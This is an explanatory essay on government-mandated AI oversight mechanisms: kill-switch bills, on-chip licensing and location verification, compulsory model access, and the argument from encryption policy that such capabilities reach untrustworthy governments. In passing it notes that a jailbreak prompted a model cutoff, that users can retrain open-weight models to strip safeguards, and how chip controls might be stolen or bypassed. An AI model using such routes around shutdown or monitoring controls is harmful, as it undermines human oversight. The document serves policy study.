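# Mandated AI oversight mechanisms and the problem of the least trustworthy jurisdiction

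## Four kinds of AI mandate and the argument against them

Mandated AI oversight mechanisms are means of inspecting, locating or stopping AI systems, or the chips they run on, that the law requires makers or operators to build in or keep. The main security argument against them, which predates the AI industry, is that a capability built for a trusted government does not stay with that government. Another government with power over the company can demand the same service, a hostile intelligence agency can steal the capability, and whoever next wins power at home inherits it without having to ask the company for anything new. On this view, legislators considering such a capability should imagine it being used by the worst government that could obtain it.

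The least trustworthy jurisdiction is the one a given observer trusts least among the governments able to compel, steal or inherit a capability. For most members of the US Congress, that is probably China. In Brussels in June 2026, it was at least partly the United States. When the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen presented a package of laws on technological sovereignty that month, she said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, as Chavez (2026) recounts in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*.

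### Where the argument comes from

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. If the keys are stored only on the phones of the two people talking, the company that carries their messages cannot read them, and a warrant served on the company yields scrambled text. Police and intelligence agencies have complained about this since the early 1990s. They have asked for exceptional access, also called lawful access, which is government access to data or systems that the ordinary user of the product did not intend.

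The best-known version is key escrow, in which a third party stores copies of the decryption keys and gives them to the authorities on a proper legal order. The US government proposed it in the 1990s as the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The wider push for escrow ended in 2000 under pressure from industry, the European Union and others, according to *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). That paper is the standard statement of the argument, and its fifteen signatories thought that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access.

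A backdoor is a way to enter or control a system that bypasses its normal protections. Hardly anyone who proposes exceptional access accepts the word. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that the bureau wanted "to use the front door", with court orders and clear legal guidance. The same dispute over the word now extends to hardware. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, says that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. *The Chip Security Act*, a supporters' page, replies that the people who want checks on chips do not want them either. Because people disagree about whether a given mandate is a backdoor, the neutral term "mandated capability" is safer. It means a legally required ability to read, locate, limit or stop a system, which the system's maker or operator must build or keep.

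### Chips, weights and who could obey an order

An AI chip is a specialised processor for training and running large AI models. Developers use thousands of them in data centres, and very few firms can design or make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow and partly because several small sites can together do the work of one large one.

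Training a model on these chips produces its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are therefore what is worth guarding or stealing, and their location matters a great deal.

Some models run only on the developer's own computers or those of a cloud company. Users send in requests but never receive the weights, so the developer can refuse or log requests and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall these "open-weight" models, because copies keep running on machines they don't know about, and users can retrain the copies to remove the built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the limits on safeguarding such models as fundamental.

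A government that wants a served model switched off can order the company running it to do so. If the model is already on thousands of private machines, no one company can carry out that order, and the government can only act on the hardware. This seems to be a large part of why people who want governments to be able to halt AI are so interested in chips.

Export controls are laws that restrict what a country's companies may supply abroad, based on the destination, use or type of customer. The United States uses them to cap the processing performance of chips sold to certain regions, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) explains. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used them for the first time to pull a working AI model off the market.

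### The four mandates

A shutdown power lets a government order an AI system slowed or stopped, and usually requires the developer to keep a "kill switch", the technical means of doing so. The current example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would give the Department of Homeland Security this authority over the most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, though Lieu wanted it passed before the year's session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

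In on-chip governance, the chip itself, firmware, or a second processor beside it enforces or checks limits on the chip's use. The leading examples are designs rather than statutes. In one design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys, the chip depends on an external licence signal, which the issuer can withhold if the chip is in a country where it is not allowed.

Compulsory model access gives officials the right to query, test or inspect a model. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, which is in force, the European Commission may request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and providers that fail to grant it can be fined. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that a request can range from access through an API, the ordinary interface through which software queries a model, up to the source code, the weights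 and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

Location verification means checking that a chip is in the country or at the site where it is permitted to be. The US example is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to come with some reliable way of checking for illegal diversion. Huizenga offered it in June as an addition to a House bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on December 3 for including a slate of chip measures in that bill.

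The checking can be quite low-tech. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips, or a trusted company can attest that its chips are all accounted for. In a more automated version, the chip exchanges signals with servers at known locations. Because signals take time to travel, the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from each server.

### Reading, stopping and locating

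These mandates differ in what they let their holder do, and the differences do not follow the division into four kinds. A mandate may let its holder read data or a model that the owner keeps secret, which threatens what security engineers call confidentiality. It may let the holder stop a system, which threatens availability, the assurance that the system will work when its users need it. It may also let the holder locate a piece of equipment and perhaps learn who has it.

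US law already treats the first two powers, to read and to stop, separately. Chavez calls the power to read the "long arm". Under the CLOUD Act, for instance, American authorities can make an American provider produce data it holds abroad. The power to stop, which he calls the "kill switch", rests on different laws, mainly those on sanctions and export controls.

The defences also differ, which seems more important. A customer who fears long-arm orders for its data can encrypt what it stores and keep the key, so that a provider that obeys the order can hand over only scrambled files. This protection is weaker while a service is processing the data, as an AI service must. There is no equivalent defence against a cutoff. Providers can offer local operators, contractual promises and a spare copy of the code in Switzerland, which may slow a cutoff down or give the customer grounds to contest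 it, but a sanctions order overrides the contract.

The June 2026 order is the clearest case of stopping. After a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling them for everyone, and the administration later reversed the order. Anthropic could comply because it controlled the models it served. Nobody had read anyone's data, and the order did not rely on a purpose-built kill switch of the kind Lieu's bill would require.

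Locating is probably the mildest of the three in its simplest form. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip could report only its general whereabouts, which would reveal less than an inspector walking round the building. But locating can overlap with both of the others. Huizenga's text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip that the rules cover, and a spy would want to read that record. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes chips that must prove where they are in order to function, which makes the location check a means of stopping them as well. Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which ties a chip's operation to a permitted area.

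Encryption policy was mostly about whether governments could read people's messages. Among the AI mandates, shutdown powers and most on-chip governance are meant to stop AI systems, and location verification is meant to locate chips. Only compulsory model access is a power to read, and it mainly lets officials examine a company's model rather than the public's messages. In its strongest form it goes beyond reading, because an official who obtains a copy of the weights has the model itself.

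Much of the dispute is about whether this difference matters, and there is a decent case that it does. A government that misuses a key can read secrets undetected for years, and nothing can make them secret again. Misuse of a shutdown power is visible, and the system can usually be turned back on, as Anthropic's models could, even if users never recover the lost weeks. An engineer could therefore agree with everything critics said about escrowed keys and still accept an off-switch without contradiction.

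The reply is that the original argument was about who ends up holding the capability, so it applies whatever the capability does. A power to stop can also have an effect without anyone using it. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never finalised the measure. The Swiss order presumably contributed to the bank's closure, but the case still suggests that "visible and reversible" understates what a cutoff can do to someone who depends on the service.

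There is one precedent for a government giving up a capability of this sort. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade the signal. A later president could withdraw a promise not to use that ability, but could not use it on satellites built without it.

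### Three positions and five questions

Those who hold the first position think the argument from encryption applies largely unchanged. They argue that if the capability is built, the least trustworthy government will get to use it, so it should not be built. Abelson and colleagues made this argument about communications, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares chip mandates to the Clipper Chip.

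On the second view, AI is different and dangerous enough that governments need these powers even at some risk of misuse. *The Closing Window* adds that if untracked chips spread widely now, governments may later be unable to restrain AI at all.

A third group acknowledges the danger and hopes to eliminate it through design. Their tools include tamper-resistant hardware, which is hard to alter or extract secrets from, and tamper-evident hardware, which shows when someone has tried. Another is multi-party control, under which a capability works only if several independent parties approve. Some proposals would require the consent of all or most of a group of governments before anyone could disable a chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours auditable, tamper-resistant modules in the chips, but concedes that it will be hard to persuade manufacturers and leading AI nations to adopt them.

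Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of abuse is worth accepting for how much protection. A good deal of it, though, comes down to five questions of fact:

1. Have outsiders actually taken over access that companies built for governments? If it has happened rarely, or only through carelessness, the third position gains most.
2. When one government obtains a capability, do others go on to demand it? The first position needs this to be true in practice as well as in principle.
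3. Is checking where a chip is a backdoor? The answer depends on what the check can reveal or control, and on what someone could later add to it.
4. Who can use a power to shut down AI systems? Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would pull the trigger, what would go off and when that would be justified.
5. What do governments gain from compulsory access to AI models? If a modest level of access tells evaluators nearly all they need, the case for handing over the weights is weak.

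## The case that a mandated capability reaches the least trustworthy government

Most of this argument comes from two papers by largely the same people. In May 1997, eleven cryptographers and security engineers published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), a study of what any system of key escrow, or "key recovery" as US officials by then preferred to call it, would need. The paper left aside whether the government should have the keys and pointed out that every proposal required a path to the readable text outside the user's control, and a very sensitive key, or collection of keys, that someone would have to protect for years. The path also had to be fast and secret. Commerce Department rules gave key holders two hours to answer an official request, at any time of day or night, without telling the owner of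 the data.

Their main finding was that the danger comes from these requirements, so a better design cannot remove it, whether it splits the keys among several agents or locks them all in one hardened building.

All eleven signed *Keys Under Doormats* eighteen years later, with four new colleagues. This time they gave much more weight to which governments would hold the keys. They asked whether a British company whose messaging app has users in China must give the Chinese police access, and whether French and German organisations would use a system that let the US government read their data when they could buy a local one that didn't. They also asked whether the United States or China could act alone if both had a claim on the keys to messages between them. These questions led them to write that "the greatest impediment to exceptional access may be jurisdiction". In the journal version, they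 changed "jurisdiction" to "the complexities of legal jurisdiction" and added that having surveillance laws does not protect privacy unless the legal system respects the rule of law.

Research published in 2012 called this "the least trusted country problem". A July 2026 paper by Peter Swire, Kenesa Ahmad and Michael Specter updates that research and concludes that the problem remains, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*. Bruce Schneier and Specter both signed *Keys Under Doormats*, so this is more a restatement of the same school of thought's view than a new verdict.

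### The argument in steps

Neither of the two main papers sets out its reasoning as a list of premises. Put in that form, and widened from keys to any mandated capability, it goes roughly like this:

1. To comply with the mandate, a company must build a means of reading, locating, limiting or stopping a system that works without the user's agreement, and must keep it ready for years.
2. That means works equally well for anyone who controls it.
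3. The company does business in many countries, and some of their governments will order it to use the means for them.
4. Nobody can protect the means so well, for so long, that no thief or corrupt insider ever gets hold of it.
5. Governments and companies change, and whoever takes one over also takes over the capabilities it holds.
6. So the capability will probably, in time, serve a government that the legislators who required it would never have trusted with it.
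7. The harm such a government could do outweighs the good that the capability does in the right hands.
8. So legislators should not require it.

Lines 6 and 8 are conclusions and the rest are premises. The engineers were least willing to assert the last premise, about harm outweighing good. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues declined to endorse or condemn any particular proposal, and wrote only that the risks and costs "may ultimately prove unacceptable". In 2015 Abelson and colleagues went further and wanted legislators to reject exceptional access unless its advocates produced a concrete technical proposal and answered a long list of questions, including who would be liable when the keys leaked and whether a company could refuse an order on human rights grounds. The flat rule "never build it" is stronger than anything in either paper.

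The slogan that the *least* trustworthy government gets the capability also claims more than line 6. The premises show at most that some unwelcome government will get it. That government may not be the worst one, because a government needs a large market to pressure a multinational company, or a good intelligence service to steal from one, and many untrustworthy governments have neither. The slogan makes more sense as a rule for planning, because legislators who mandate a capability cannot choose who later gets access to it with a court order or a stolen password.

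### Three routes

Every version of the argument needs the first two premises, that someone builds the capability and that it works for whoever controls it. The capability can then reach the least trustworthy government in three ways, each of which relies on a different premise.

One route is a legal demand, which relies on premise 3, that other governments will order the company to use the capability it already has. The company's own staff then operate the capability as designed, but for a second government, without any failure of security. In 2015, Britain was promising a law to compel American companies to give its police access, and China had hinted that it might require the same. Abelson and colleagues, writing that year, expected other countries to follow. A company can escape such a demand by leaving the market, as Google had partly done in China and Russia, so this route is strongest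 where a government controls a market that the company is unwilling to leave.

It is less clear how far one country's mandate causes another's. Daskal argues in *International Spillover Effects* that American policy affects what happens abroad, that foreign policies affect how well any American rule works, and that even a decision to mandate nothing has consequences elsewhere. Some governments would presumably demand the capability whatever the United States did, but a US mandate would make those demands easier to meet because the capability would already exist.

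The capability can also be stolen. This argument relies on premise 4, that nobody can guard it perfectly. A store of keys is worth far more to a thief than any one user's key, so it attracts more capable thieves. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues worried at least as much about insiders, who might betray the system out of ideology or greed, or because they were blackmailed. They also counted more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, any of which might send a request that the key holder would have to authenticate within hours. By 2015 they could cite real cases, such as when attackers used a phone network's lawful-access features to wiretap Greek ministers.

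The last route is inheritance, which relies on premise 5, that lawful holders change. In the 1997 example, a company that stores keys may go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor, and the new owner must keep the ability to decrypt. Control of a government also changes, through elections or coups. Abelson and colleagues gave this less attention than theft, though they warned that abuse could become institutionalised within a "rogue company or government", for instance if national agencies used the keys to help their own country's firms. *More on the Going Dark Debate* (Schneier, 2016) lists the warning signs that Schneier and his co-authors look for in access proposals, including the assumption that human rights and the rule of law prevail throughout the world.

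Any one of the three routes is enough to reach line 6, so someone who rejects the argument has to block all three. Better security helps against theft, but it does nothing about a valid court order from another country or a new president who is legally entitled to use the capability.

### The answer a company loses

A company ordered to unlock a phone or switch off a machine can sometimes reply that it has no way to do so. If that is true, the order achieves nothing, however powerful the government behind it. Once the company has built that capability, it can only argue that it should not have to use it, and it must make that argument separately in every country, before judges who may not be independent.

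The same reasoning explains why security engineers like to destroy keys. In a system with forward secrecy, the two ends of a conversation create a fresh key and delete it afterwards, so a later thief or government has no key to take. Key recovery requires someone to keep that key or another way to read the text, and the risk lasts as long as that access exists. In a January 2026 commentary for CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, John Ackerly made a similar point about Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption, writing that encryption "becomes conditional" when the provider retains recovery keys.

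A company that lacks the ability to comply with a government's order is only partly protected. The government can ban the product or pass a law requiring the company to build the missing ability, and Apple's disputes with governments have partly been about demands of that kind. But demanding a redesign takes longer than serving an order and is harder to do quietly. This protection is modest and depends on how free the country's politics are.

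For AI, the strength of this point depends heavily on who runs the system. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can already withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so it can't tell a government that it is unable to. A law requiring the developer to keep an off-switch would add comparatively little to this risk, although it would prevent the developer from giving up the ability. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips that customers install themselves, and it says it has built in no way to disable them. If a law required one, Nvidia could no longer tell Washington or Beijing that it is unable to disable its chips.

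### An illustration: one holder and twenty

Suppose that each holder of a capability has a 1% chance per year of misusing it or losing control of it, and that these failures are independent across holders and years. The 1% is an invented figure. A single holder would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten years (1 − 0.99^10). Twenty holders would have 200 chances to fail over the same period, so the chance of at least one failure would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

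If *n* holders each have a yearly failure rate of *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). Each government that obtains the capability through a legal demand increases *n* and therefore the chance of a theft or a bad succession somewhere.

Holders may not fail independently. If they share a weakness, such as the same supplier's software, they tend to fail together. In the extreme case where all twenty fail at the same moment or not at all, the ten-year chance of any failure drops back to 10%, but that failure compromises all twenty at once. Failures can also spread. If one government's misuse encourages another's, or a thief uses one agency's credentials to fool the next, the yearly rate rises above 1%.

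Assuming the same failure rate for every holder also obscures the risk from the worst one. A badly run agency with a 10% yearly chance of failure has about a 65% chance of failing within ten years, however well the other nineteen holders are run.

The sum also assumes that one holder's failure is enough. If several holders had to cooperate before anyone could use the capability, adding holders could make it safer. In both papers, the engineers objected that police needed the keys too quickly for this. Splitting the keys adds cost and delay, and someone still has to assemble the whole key at the end. That objection may not apply to every AI mandate. Several parties would have time to confer over a chip licence renewed every few months, though probably not over an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system.

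The AI proposals also start with far fewer than 17,000 agencies. An American shutdown power would begin with one department and a handful of developers, which is much closer to the 10% case than the 87% case. Whether it stays close to the 10% case depends on how many other governments obtain the same power.

### The argument applied to AI

In August 2025, CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, reported that Chinese regulators were alleging that Nvidia's chips might contain backdoors, while the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. That month, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips had any such features and argued that they never should. Nvidia said building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres,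 and it called a control that can disable them remotely a single point of failure.

That is mainly the theft route. Nvidia also objects to the lawful holder's power, comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides you shouldn't be driving. It distinguishes such controls from the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. Nvidia's claim that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor is weaker, because a control that Congress requires by public statute would hardly be secret, and advocates of such controls could agree with the claim as written.

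CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (2026) extends the argument from chips to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. As agents move into banking, power grids and water supply, it argues, their mandatory off-switch becomes a weak point in all three. Foreign governments would also hesitate to use American agents that Washington could order shut down.

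The essayist admits that the Clipper analogy "has its limits". Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas the AI bill threatens the availability of systems. The essayist quickly moves on because both create a deliberate point of failure, but the difference changes what a thief gains. Using a stolen off-switch even once would reveal the theft, which is not true of a stolen key, so a hostile government would do best to save the switch for a war or a crisis. That makes routine abuse less likely but leaves the worst case just as severe.

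*Keys Under Doormats* gives the essayist some support. Abelson and colleagues compared exceptional access to a rule that every airliner must be controllable from the ground. They wrote that such a rule would be welcome during a hijacking, but that nobody takes the idea seriously because it is too complex, costly and risky. Controlling an aircraft remotely doesn't involve reading messages, so they evidently thought at least part of their reasoning applied to powers of control.

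Daniel Castro makes a different argument, about reciprocity, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (2024). He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in response to proposals from two others, RAND and the Center for New American Security. Under one proposal, a chip would need a new licence after a set amount of computation. If an Indian company resold its chips to a Chinese firm, Nvidia or the US government could refuse the next licence and leave the chips useless.

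Castro argues that Americans would be outraged if a foreign government put a similar control into products used in the United States, so they should not lend the idea "a veneer of legitimacy" by adopting it themselves. US officials had recently warned that China might remotely access or disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. Castro was less worried about a second RAND proposal, which would limit how chips can connect to one another and would not involve a licence that someone could withhold.

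This argument bears on the legal-demand route, but it also assumes that American restraint would make other governments more restrained. Governments often object to things they do themselves, and China might require such controls regardless. Castro's point about allies seems stronger. Allies can refuse to buy the chips, and he expects that even close ones would dislike depending on hardware that Washington could turn off.

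Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate. It wants to sell chips abroad, customers who suspect a hidden switch may buy elsewhere, and better tracking would help the US government enforce limits on Nvidia's sales. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill. Its piece on chip smuggling, *The Chip Security Act*, raises the possibility that companies such as Nvidia oppose enforcement because they are "afraid of what we'll find". Castro and the CyberScoop essayist do not mention who funds their work, but Castro's first objection is the cost to American chipmakers, and much of his case is about their competitiveness.

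The 1997 paper involved similar interests, since some of its co-authors worked for Sun Microsystems, AT&T and Microsoft, which had their own reasons to dislike key recovery. Nvidia's motive is a good reason to check its factual claims about its products, but it has no bearing on whether a remote off-switch attracts thieves.

### Least trustworthy to whom?

China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), made much the same case as Nvidia in a commentary on the Chip Security Act. It warned that an American agency could one day monitor and disable hardware "from halfway across the world", that hackers could attack the trackers and switches, and that companies relying on US-made chips would have to worry about who controlled the chips. Many members of Congress would raise the same objections if Beijing had this power over hardware used in the United States.

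CGTN also told its audience that the bill provides for a remote kill switch, and the CyberScoop essayist describes it as mandating one. Supporters reply in *The Chip Security Act* that the text cannot be read as requiring one. Even the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a critic, describes the bill only as instructing the Commerce Department to assess whether further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch, are needed. A customer who distrusts the United States government may not find that very reassuring, since one of its own departments would make the assessment.

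The argument is also much shorter for such a customer. An American who fears China has to defend one of the three routes by which a capability built for Washington would reach Beijing. A Chinese company, or a European ministry worried about an American cutoff, can skip premises 3 to 5 because the government it trusts least has the capability from the start. Many Americans could make the same argument after an election whose result they opposed.

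Disagreement over which governments can be trusted is a large part of the jurisdiction problem. Abelson and colleagues asked which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part in an international system of access, and how anyone would decide. An American list of those countries would look very different from a Chinese one, and whoever held access to a chip sold in both countries would have to be on both lists.

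## The case that AI differs from encryption and needs these powers

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Few people would call those systems backdoors. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses them to explain what a kill switch is. In September 2026, one of Anthropic's co-founders told the BBC that kill switches may need to be mandatory for AI, according to *Can we shut down AI?* (Digital Journal, 2026). *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump has hinted at something similar, saying that we "always have something to stop them".

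But a refinery's owner controls its shutdown system, while supporters of AI mandates want governments to control AI shutdown systems or be able to order their use. These supporters therefore have to explain why the objection to escrowed keys should not rule out AI mandates too.

### Losing the ability to stop

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that if governments wait, several current trends could take away their ability to halt AI. He wants them to keep that ability in case they later decide that the danger is unacceptable, but he doesn't ask them to halt AI now.

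The restraint he has in mind would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody was using them for banned training. He focuses on training because it needs far more hardware than running the finished model. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer cannot prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy.

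Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and another six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untraceable chips. Nobody knows how much spread is too much, so a government that waits for a clear sign may act too late. He therefore wants governments to act early by requiring always-on location tracking in new chips, looking for existing stockpiles and steering small buyers towards renting cloud computing power.

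But a control built into hardware is hard to reverse too. A chip that must prove its location to function will depend on that check for its whole working life, whoever is in government. None of Barnett's fifteen pathways involves a government abusing the controls. That omission is reasonable in a paper about losing the option of restraint, but a legislator has to consider both dangers. Barnett also says that chip monitoring must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Abelson and colleagues doubted that anyone could protect a store of keys that well for years.

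Chip controls also become less useful as training needs less computation. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally able one would need about 400 in five years at the slowest of those rates (100,000 ÷ 3^5), or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest (100,000 ÷ 60^2). Barnett accepts that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well, so the powers governments need would grow over time.

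His case for acting early seems sound, but it supports some of his measures better than others. Governments could protect whistleblowers, keep the number of chip factories small and require developers to report dangerous capabilities without putting any new control in a chip. Steering small buyers to the cloud wouldn't need a new chip control either, although it would leave them dependent on a company that can cut them off.

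### The switch that developers already have

A developer can already withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, so a law requiring it to keep that ability would give thieves little new to try to steal. The June 2026 export order had the effect of a "global kill switch", as Rozenshtein (2026) put it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, take this argument further in defending Plan A, their July 2026 proposal for the United States and China to slow AI down together. Séb Krier, who had worked for the British government, objected that the plan would give the state the structures it needs for deep repression. They replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US president can already take over a company's work under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private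 industry, or destroy its revenue with export controls. They asked how their plan gave him any more power than that.

One answer is that a legal duty also settles who may order a model withdrawn. At present, an official who wants this has to find a statute that seems to apply, and the developer can dispute whether it does. A kill-switch law would end most of that dispute. It would name the department in charge and probably set a deadline, which the developer's staff would practise meeting. This would help in a real emergency, but it would be just as useful to a president who wanted to punish a company.

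If the president can already ruin an AI company when he pleases, that is also a reason to narrow his powers. Krier objected more specifically that Plan A's checks would catch a country breaking the deal but would not prevent a state from abusing its powers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues replied that the monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see. That would make secret abuse harder, but it would do less to stop a government willing to abuse its powers openly.

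For hosted models, then, supporters are largely right that the duty adds little risk of theft, and the main dispute is over who can give the orders. They can't make the same claim about theft for open-weight models or for chips that customers install themselves.

### Few sites, many users

An encryption mandate affects billions of personal devices, whereas AI chips sit mostly in large data centres. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield also said this reasoning would weaken if, for example, algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training over many sites.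 Barnett now counts both among the trends that threaten restraint.

Plan A relies on this concentration. Its main text, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. Companies would publish their research, and Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* (2026) that they should disclose "everything but the model weights". The document is a recommendation, and its authors give it or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

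Under the plan, the two governments would put auditors in the chip factories and trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. They would then move the chips to licensed sites that both could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

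Each side could also destroy the other's newer computing power if the deal collapsed, which the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo's reason is that the world keeps adding chips during a slowdown. If the deal then failed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster than before.

Several readers called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The same blogger, who had written some of Plan A's text, answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), which compares the chip rules to American rules on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government and accept inspections. Doctors and patients find the system maddening, and it sometimes causes shortages, but it has not turned the country into a surveillance state.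 The blogger argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. The blogger guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoyance.

Ordinary devices would be outside the rules. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $40,000, so a cheap laptop does not contain one, and Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The essay also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to certify how well those customers' own customers guard the chips. The blogger had not seen any of Plan A's critics object to these requirements.

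The blogger concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, and might require a tax on consumer devices if their production grew fast enough. A less idealistic government could also pass the open-weight ban, which concentrates power, and leave out the rules meant to spread power.

The comparison with medicines works for registration and inspection but not for the switch, because American drug law does not let China halt an American factory. Plan A's chips would eventually run software that lets either the United States or China stop their work at any time, with cruder kill switches until that software was ready. Either country could act alone, unlike under a control that needs several parties to agree. If each had the invented 1% yearly chance of failure used earlier, the chance of at least one misusing or losing control of the switch within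 ten years would be about 18%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China might stop everyone's chips to gain an advantage if it calculated that its economy depended less on them than America's did. An unstable American president might do the same for no good reason. Radar stations can detect a nuclear launch, but the warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Plan A also has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before either side stops the chips. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban.

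The critique's other objection is about privacy, which brings the argument much closer to the encryption debate. Inspectors would be able to read what passes through the data centres, and in the scenario most of the economy would be using AI there by the 2030s. Under Plan A, some consumer services would have "zero data retention", meaning the company keeps no record of what users ask. But the computing power with a firm promise of this is capped at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. A middle tier of 100 million would have only a probabilistic version, and a further 100 billion would be allowed with no such promise. If all three caps were full, about a millionth of the computing power would have the firm protection.

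One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing and without the open-weight ban. The author agreed that governments could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought every rival plan had the same weakness. On the lack of a procedure, the author invited better ideas and argued that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present race.

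Controls at fewer sites are easier to guard, but anyone who breaches them reaches far more people at once, as with a store of escrowed keys. The blogger is right that inspecting a few large companies is normal regulation. That argument is much weaker as a defence of equipment that can read customers' conversations or let a rival government turn the chips off.

### Limits written into law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a narrower power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, 2026, he compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter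 deployment" or reverse a release.

Amodei would restrict this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He worries that it will soon be unsafe to trust either governments or companies fully with AI, and wants checks on both. He suggests that judges or a legal review panel might control the off-switch for fully autonomous weapons.

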